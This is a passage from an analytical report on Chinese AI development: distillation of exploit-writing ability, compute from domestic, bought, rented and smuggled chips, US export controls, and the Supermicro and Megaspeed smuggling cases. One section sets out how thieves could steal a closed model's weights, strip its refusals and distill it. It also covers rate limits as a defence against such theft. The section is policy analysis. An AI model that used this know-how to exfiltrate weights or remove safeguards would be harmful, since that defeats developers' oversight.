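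Moonshot could settle the matter by publishing what went into K3's later training, and Anthropic could help by saying what the suspicious accounts asked. Outside researchers could also compare K3's performance on exploits with its performance on equally specialised programming that Claude answers freely, such as debugging a compiler. Doing badly only at exploits would support The Decoder's explanation, while doing badly at both would make a lack of practice more likely. For a controlled test, researchers could train two copies of one base model on a teacher model's answers, include exploit answers in only one set, and compare how well the copies perform on exploits.

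### Stealing the weights

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would get everything the model learned in training and would need only enough compute to run it. The copy would lack the developer's classifiers and account checks, and the thief could remove its refusals, as users of open-weight models do. The thief could then train another model on the copy's answers to any question about exploits, bypassing whatever protection the safeguards give against distillation.

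The files are large but not unmanageable. American companies keep the size of their models secret, but one with as many parameters as K3, stored at one byte each, would fill 2.8 terabytes. A portable drive can hold that, and a connection of one gigabit per second could carry it in

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{9}} = 22{,}400 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little over six hours. A company can make such a theft much harder by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At a hundredth of that speed the transfer would take 26 days, giving security staff time to notice it.

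No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. The closest known case is that of a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those secrets concerned Google's chips and the software that runs its data centres. The best-known leak of weights involved no hacking. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it for anyone to download. Both cases involved people with legitimate access, whom a firewall would not have stopped. The lack of known state thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a successful spy would keep quiet and a company might never find out.

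Published assessments of laboratory security have not been encouraging. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described five levels of protection for model weights. They concluded that it would take years to reach the highest level, which should withstand the most capable states. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that targeted it specifically. Both assessments predate Mythos Preview, which gave foreign states a stronger reason to steal weights.

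A pause that delayed new American models would delay the best models available to thieves by just as long. A stolen model normally falls behind within months as its developer releases better ones. During a pause it would stay close to the frontier, so a single theft would be worth more, but companies would also have longer to secure the next model before training it.

### If Chinese developers could manage alone

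The strongest objection to this argument is that Chinese developers may not need American models, and it is largely true. If they could reach the same level by themselves, hosted access and distillation would save them only time and money, and slowing the American frontier would not stop them. How much a pause would slow them depends on how much time American models save them.

Suppose Chinese models now reach each level of ability $L$ months after American ones, and would take $m$ months longer without American help. A pause then delays the next American model by $d$ months. Chinese developers can wait and learn from it, arriving $d + L$ months after its original date, or press on alone and arrive after $L + m$. They will take whichever route is quicker, so the pause delays them by

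$$\min(d, m) \text{ months}, \qquad \text{which makes} \qquad s = \frac{\min(d, m)}{d}.$$

The current lag, $L$, is five months. If American help saves Chinese developers three months, a six-month pause delays their models by three months, so $s$ is 0.5. An 18-month pause also delays them by only three months, and Chinese developers would reach the new level ten months before the Americans. If American help saves them a year, a six-month pause delays them by the full six months. The delay for Russian hackers and criminal gangs is capped in the same way, as long as they can download the Chinese models.

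Nobody has measured $m$, and the evidence on it is mixed. Chinese developers are short of chips, so distillation saves them computing power that they can't easily buy, and the agencies' claim of significantly shorter timelines is plausible. But Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in the year between K2 and K3 is close to the threefold yearly gain that several researchers estimate for the industry. If the company's figure is right, its own methods are improving at nearly the normal pace. Distillation also doesn't prove dependence, since Thinking Machines, an American company with no need to evade chip controls, distilled Kimi when that was convenient.

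For hacking in particular, $m$ may be small. Mythos Preview was never sold publicly, so Z.ai could not have distilled it through ordinary accounts. GLM-5.3 still came close to it at exploits within about five months. Answers from American models may have improved the general reasoning that this skill builds on, but Z.ai seems to have added the skill on its own.

In April Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting and stopping distillation. If the companies do stop most of it, the change in Chinese models' lag in hacking would show how much time American models had been saving Chinese developers. If the lag stays near five months, they were saving little time. If it grows to a year, they were saving about seven months, and a six-month pause would hold Chinese models back by the full six months.

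## The computing power China makes, buys and rents

How quickly Chinese developers could advance without American help depends largely on how much compute they have. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip count by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. Epoch AI's total for the leading chip designers was then 20 million, so Chinese developers could use about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute. A second ChinaTalk writer made an independent estimate based on the compute Chinese models need for training and serving, and also got about 2.8 million.

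| Lawful source | Compute (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought from American companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Smuggled chips make up the remaining 450,000 or so. Without the rented chips, China's total is 1.8 million H100e, or 9 per cent of the world's, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of about 10 per cent.

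### Chips made in China

An AI chip has a logic die, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data. China has trouble making both.

American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine circuits in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the process its Taiwanese rival TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. A larger share of SMIC's chips are also defective. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of its advanced chips worked, compared with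 90 per cent at TSMC.

A company can make up for sparse transistors with a larger die, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density $D$, the share of dies of area $A$ that work is about

$$Y = e^{-DA}.$$

Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950, its flagship AI chip for 2026, to get more working chips. The dies are roughly 400 square millimetres, compared with roughly 665 for the Ascend 910C that came before it. If half of all 400-square-millimetre dies work, only about 32 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies will. The Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

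Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024 (Covington 2024). Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, of which only 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Some earlier Chinese chips also contained foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

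Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, so Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much compute. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's count. If the other Chinese designers keep their share, China makes about 5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

Huawei's output could fall further relative to Nvidia's before it recovers. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100e in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, still less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

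The largest American sites are also far bigger than Huawei's. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100e and the power for its computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. That is less than a third of the world average in January 2026.

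These figures seem hard to reconcile with a statement DeepSeek made in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, the company said that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. But these chips are best suited to serving models to users. Huawei designed the version with slower memory for the stage in which a model reads a prompt, which takes a lot of calculation and moves relatively little data. "Substantial" could also mean a tenth of DeepSeek's traffic or most of it.

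Training is harder, because tens of thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. There have been signs of progress since then. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. Even if Ascend chips are never used to train a leading model, they would help Chinese developers train one, because each Ascend chip used to answer users' questions can free an Nvidia chip for training.

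### Chips bought from American companies

The October 2022 controls set limits on a chip's calculating speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the US government restricted those chips too. It also began requiring licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then designed the H20, which Chinese customers could buy without a licence until April 2025. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would grant licences for the H20.

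Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which account for nearly half of the 460,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) that China bought lawfully. Counting H20s in H100e understates their value. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the calculating power of Nvidia's H200, but its memory is so fast that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models.

The present rules on the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, date from January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, moved the chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China at half of what its maker ships to American users. The seller must show that the exports will not divert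 manufacturing capacity from American customers, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips travel through the United States so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In July a US Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent received the first Chinese-approved deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company was understood to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

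Nvidia's sales of licensed chips of this generation to China reached $2.4 billion in the third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, which together provide about 9 per cent as much compute as Huawei will make all year. The sales then stopped, and Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November that the company no longer expected any, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, who thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for domestic chips than keep relying on better American ones.

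### Chips rented abroad

For years Chinese developers could generally rent controlled chips abroad, because export controls traditionally apply to shipments, and a developer in China can use a chip over the internet without it entering the country. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

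Rented compute is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known overseas project and added a multiplier for projects nobody has found. The most important known project is a cluster in Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges, and the median result was 1,026,000 H100e.

The delay in sending data over long distances doesn't seem to prevent Chinese developers from using much of this overseas computing power for large training runs. The chips in a training run have to communicate quickly with each other, but they are all in the same building, and it matters little if an engineer's command from Beijing arrives a fraction of a second later. ChinaTalk thinks the delay will probably be a barrier, but a reader of its article suggested that China's own limits on sending user data abroad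 are probably a bigger one.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips outright for their foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and this also appeared to suspend the licence requirement for such sales. A year later the department announced that it would enforce the requirement, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported. BIS (2026) maintained in its guidance that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them.

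Moonshot is alleged to have had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Kratsios accused it in July of obtaining restricted chips abroad. Each GB300 combines a general-purpose processor with Nvidia's B300 AI chips, which on paper do almost seven times as many calculations per second as an Ascend 950. Moonshot broke the rules if it bought the chips without a licence, but it may have done nothing unlawful at the time if it rented them from a foreign company. Other Chinese developers may have done the same. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on this family of chips, possibly in data centres outside China.

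Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American.

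The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800, which gives

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}.$$

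About 220 B300s, or three of Nvidia's standard racks, would reach the same limit. A developer with 760 H100s would need about a century for a training run of $10^{27}$ operations, the estimated size of the run that trained Mythos Preview, but could still use the chips for experiments or to serve customers. A data centre company cannot get round the limit by dividing a large cluster among several buildings, because the rule adds together sites that work as a unit.

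The rule has gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see, but the chips that run these systems can also train language models. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", but an operator with all the chips it needs has less reason to worry about those restrictions. Morrison Foerster also says that some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, so operators may challenge them.

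Lenders reacted within days. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for Asian data centres that serve Chinese companies, faced delays, extra reviews or too few lenders, though nobody had cancelled a deal. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. The lower figure would buy 1.1 million B300s at about $40,000 each. That is some 3.7 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk counted for China from all sources. Some of those chips would have served other customers, and part of the money would have gone on networking equipment. Even so, the forecast suggests that rented compute was about to grow quickly.

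A future administration could reverse the rule as easily as the current one issued it. The Remote Access Security Act, which would write controls on remote use into law, passed the House 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

If the November rule holds, it also weakens the argument that an American construction limit would send chips abroad to serve Chinese users. The earlier example with 100 chips assumed that a tenth of the displaced chips would do so. Malaysia was the obvious place for this, but most buyers there now need an American licence.

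### Whether the controls have worked

Those who think the controls work point out that China makes only about a twentieth as much AI compute as Nvidia. China's technology leaders played down expectations in January 2026 because of the compute gap with the United States (eWeek, *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if looser rules had let China obtain three million H200s in 2026, it would have gained more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

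People who think the controls fail point out that Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about five months at hacking. They also argue that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips are running popular models and starting to train new ones. A Huawei executive went further in 2025, claiming that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That is hard to believe, because Huawei relies on foreign dies and memory.

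Both sides can be right about the facts, because a follower needs less compute than the leader did to reach the same level of ability. Methods improve, and the follower already knows which ideas worked. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a follower five months behind needs 63 per cent of what the leader used. If it falls 16-fold a year, the median in MIRI's analysis of catch-up, the follower needs 32 per cent.

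The same reasoning gives a rough prediction of the lag. Suppose the leader has $R$ times as much compute as the follower, both stocks grow by a factor $c$ each year, and the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor $a$ each year. The follower can now match what the leader did $L$ years ago if $R = (ca)^L$, so

$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln c + \ln a}.$$

The United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 14.4 million of the 20 million H100e, about five times what Chinese developers can use. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the formula predicts these lags in months:

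| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chinese compute as ChinaTalk counted it (2.8 million H100e) | Without rented chips (1.8 million) | With three million H200s added (5.8 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9.8 | 12.4 | 5.4 |
| 10-fold | 6.1 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 16-fold | 5.3 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

China can therefore have a fivefold shortage of chips and still lag by only about five months. Less compute means a longer wait in every row, so the short lag doesn't show that compute is unimportant. Taking away all the rented chips would eventually add one to three months to the lag, and open-weight models would reach foreign hackers that much later. Selling China three million H200s would have made those models available two to four months sooner.

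This crude model treats each country as one developer and assumes that both spend the same share of their compute on training. A lag of five months could also have other causes, such as distillation or unusually good Chinese engineers. And the controls tested so far were leaky, because more than a third of Chinese developers' compute came from rentals that Washington hardly restricted until November.

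The model also gives a first estimate of $m$, the extra months Chinese developers would need without American help. The faster rates in the table include what followers gain by learning from leaders. If American progress stopped, there would be less and less to learn, and the threefold rate, which comes mostly from better methods, would be more accurate. Chinese developers would then reach each new level 9.8 months after the Americans would have, instead of five, so $m$ is a little under five months. Across ChinaTalk's range for Chinese compute, $m$ runs from one and a half to seven and a half months.

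With $m$ near five, a six-month American pause would delay Chinese models by about five months, and an 18-month pause would delay them no longer. The delay would grow by about a month if Chinese developers lost their rented chips, because it would be harder for them to make progress on their own. It could be shorter for hacking tools, given how quickly Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to write exploits.

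## How many AI chips are smuggled into China

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought between 450,000 and 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of American chips into China. That is half to three-quarters of the computing power of the chips Chinese companies have made themselves. The true figure could be as low as 200,000 or as high as 1.6 million, because every estimate starts from the few schemes that journalists or police have uncovered.

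### How the trade works

Most chip smuggling begins with a sale that looks lawful. A company in a country where firms can legally buy advanced Nvidia chips, such as Malaysia, orders servers and tells the seller it will use them itself. It then ships the servers to China under a false description, a step known as diversion. A broker in China sells them to the final user, often for one and a half to two times the original price.

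The last step, selling the chips inside China, happens fairly openly because it is not illegal there. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

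CNAS describes two main smuggling routes. Shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers, while real cloud companies buy large numbers directly from manufacturers and send part of each order to China. Fortune (2026) reported that in one prosecuted case of the first type, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Police stopped two more shipments.

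### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest known case involves Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men had a company in South-East Asia order servers as if for its own use, and it bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

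Prosecutors give a value for only part of the servers that reached China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They showed these to Supermicro's auditors in August 2025 and later used some of them to try to pass a US Commerce Department inspection.

Most of this remains an allegation. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. On 8 December prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, who owns a Chinese electronics company. Shao and Chang are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not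 charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals".

The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) also alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran chips for Alibaba in Johor. Before the new indictment, the main public evidence against Megaspeed was that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000.

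The other 50,000 chips may have gone to China, been in storage, or been at sites Nvidia did not check. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Congress in early December that his company had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

### Counting from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the total number of AI chips smuggled into China. It makes one estimate by counting smuggled chips as they leave the lawful market and another by counting them as they go on sale in China, then combines the two.

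The diversion count starts from a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some reports may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers got there. For Megaspeed, it allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips did. It then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light:

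$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{alleged chips} \times \text{share that reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}.$$

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's best guess is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based this partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, about a third. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching one smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments.

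This count gives a median of 530,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, this implies that about 130,000 H100e from the known cases reached China. The table shows how the total varies when only the detection rate changes, and what it would be if every allegation were true.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if 130,000 H100e from known cases reached China | Total if all 282,000 did |
|---|---|---|
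| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 260,000 | 564,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 | 353,000 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90 per cent of the alleged chips. If big schemes are easier to find than small ones, most of the undetected trade consists of small schemes, and investigators may have found well over a quarter of the total volume. But the Supermicro scheme allegedly began in October 2023, more than two years before the indictment, so there could be others of its size that nobody has made public.

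The two cases may also overlap, because the December indictment alleges that some of the Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed. In April, Epoch AI judged that Megaspeed and the front company in the Supermicro case were different firms with different suppliers. That may well be right, but the same servers could still appear in both cases. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also counted in the Supermicro total, the list's total would fall from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000.

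### Counting from sellers in China

The resale count multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling somewhere between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each, which is near the middle of both ranges, would sell 120,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which raises the total to

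$$\frac{75 \times 1{,}600}{0.82} \approx 146{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

The real total could be much higher if a few dealers handle very large volumes. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in about three months in 2025, after the US government stopped sales of the H20, and that one dealer handled nearly $400 million of them.

The resale count's median is 700,000 H100e over both years. Epoch AI gives this count less weight than the diversion count because indictments contain firmer numbers than interviews with dealers. The combined median is still 660,000, closer to the resale figure, because both counts include a small chance of a very large total and averaging them raises the median. The combined estimate's 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

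Epoch AI estimates that China's lawfully bought and domestically made chips amounted to about 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of the compute inside China at the median, a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end. These shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How the estimates compare

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used the 140,000 estimate for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025.

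| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (H100e) | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (H100e) | no estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total (H100e) | no estimate | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| 90% range for the total | no estimate | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is higher than CNAS's because ChinaTalk counted each smuggled chip as an H100, while CNAS assumed that about a third were weaker A100s. The estimates differ more for 2025. Epoch AI thinks about half of that year's smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, and a B200 has about 2.5 times the compute of an H100. Applying Epoch AI's mix to ChinaTalk's chip count would raise ChinaTalk's 2025 figure to about 370,000 H100e, closing a third of the gap between the two estimates. The rest of the gap remains because Epoch AI estimates that more chips were smuggled.

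These estimates share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's model, and Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers and their sales largely from CNAS. The estimates also change a lot with each new case. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

Customs records offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz that Epoch AI published in September 2026, compared what China and Malaysia reported about the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference well, because smugglers have to mislead Malaysian officials but have little reason to lie to Chinese customs.

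If the missing $3.2 billion consisted entirely of AI servers, at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would be about 180,000 H100e, or more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, through one country. But customs records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Malaysia, for example, may not count goods that only pass through its ports. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. The data make a total in the low tens of thousands hard to believe, but they aren't precise enough to show whether the true figure is 300,000 or a million.

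### What smuggled chips mean for hacking

No public evidence shows that smuggled chips have gone to a Chinese hacking unit. The closest evidence concerns the wider military. The US attorney in the Supermicro case said that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) reports that Shao's company makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

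C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Such institutions could do research on hacking, but C4ADS does not say in its summary that they used the chips for it. A secret hacking unit would be unlikely to publish its purchases, so such units could have bought smuggled chips even though there is no public evidence of it.

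Chip smuggling probably affects hackers mainly through the Chinese AI models they download. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, although the developers of the other 20 may have used American chips they bought lawfully.

The earlier formula for the lag between Chinese and American models gives a rough size for this effect. Chinese developers have about 2.4 million H100e from lawful sources, including rented chips. If smuggling adds $S$ million, it shortens their lag in years by

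$$\frac{\ln\left(1 + S/2.4\right)}{\ln c + \ln a},$$

where $c$ (yearly growth in compute) is again 2.5 and $a$ (yearly fall in the compute needed) is between 3 and 60.

| Smuggled compute (H100e) | Months by which it shortens the Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| 290,000 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 452,000 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| 660,000 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 1.6 million | 1.2 to 3.0 |

At either median, ending smuggling would therefore delay the Chinese models that hackers use by roughly two to six weeks, once developers had felt the full loss of chips. The delay would be shorter if developers could rent replacements, and it might also be shorter because smuggled chips are less useful than lawful ones. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia will not service smuggled chips, which makes faults in a large training cluster harder to fix.

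### Would a construction limit feed smuggling?

A national construction limit could leave more American chips for sale abroad, and some of them would probably end up in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3% of the world's AI compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Another 18% or so had gone to countries other than the United States and China. Roughly a seventh of the compute that companies in those countries bought was therefore diverted to China.

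In the earlier example with 100 new units of compute, owners resold 28.8 blocked units abroad. If smugglers diverted a seventh of those too, China would gain about four units, more than the 2.9 the example allowed for rental and diversion together. The amount smuggled would more than double. A shortage of powered data centres in third countries would not prevent this, because diverted servers only pass through those countries. According to the March indictment, the front company in the Supermicro case had far too little space to use what it bought.

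The share could easily be lower than a seventh. Smugglers also need front companies, buyers with cash and sellers who ask few questions, and a surplus of chips would not automatically produce more of these. Most of the blocked chips would belong to a few large American cloud companies, which could move them to their own sites abroad or cancel their orders.

But cancelled orders would leave Nvidia and the server makers looking for new customers, and the Supermicro case suggests that short supply has sometimes limited smuggling. When the company began taking orders for a new batch of servers in July 2025, Liaw allegedly texted Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" Prosecutors also say that when compliance staff had doubts about some purchases, Liaw pressed them to speed up their reviews. A manufacturer with unsold stock would have more reason to rush such reviews.

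New York's pause is far too small to create such a surplus. Most smuggling schemes begin with a seemingly legal sale to a third country. The export clause in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would make smuggling harder by banning those sales. Smugglers would then have to get chips out of the United States itself or take chips already installed abroad.

### Enforcement since 2025

Smuggling kept growing for most of 2025 despite enforcement. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, Supermicro says it stopped selling to the company in February 2025, and Nvidia stopped in June. Yet according to Epoch AI's figures, the compute smuggled into China tripled between 2024 and 2025. The ban on H20 sales contributed to this growth by giving Chinese buyers a stronger motive to look for smuggled chips.

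The Commerce Department's export control bureau also had little money to enforce the controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported deals, while the bureau's enforcement budget was $55 million a year. CNAS proposed that manufacturers add software that would let owners prove their chips were not in China. Smugglers would find it much harder to pass this check by using a warehouse full of replicas.

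Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country, and its customs officers have begun to catch shipments. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers declared as computer components at Kuala Lumpur airport, worth about US$13 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). In October they stopped another US$12.2 million of servers, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together the two shipments were worth about 1 per cent as much as the servers in the Supermicro case.

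Governments still cooperate poorly. In November, Singapore complained that American officials had given it "limited information or assistance" in its investigation of Megaspeed, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). A Malaysian minister had said days earlier that Speedmatrix was not under investigation. The ministry then said it had not cleared anyone and was checking whether chips had left the country.

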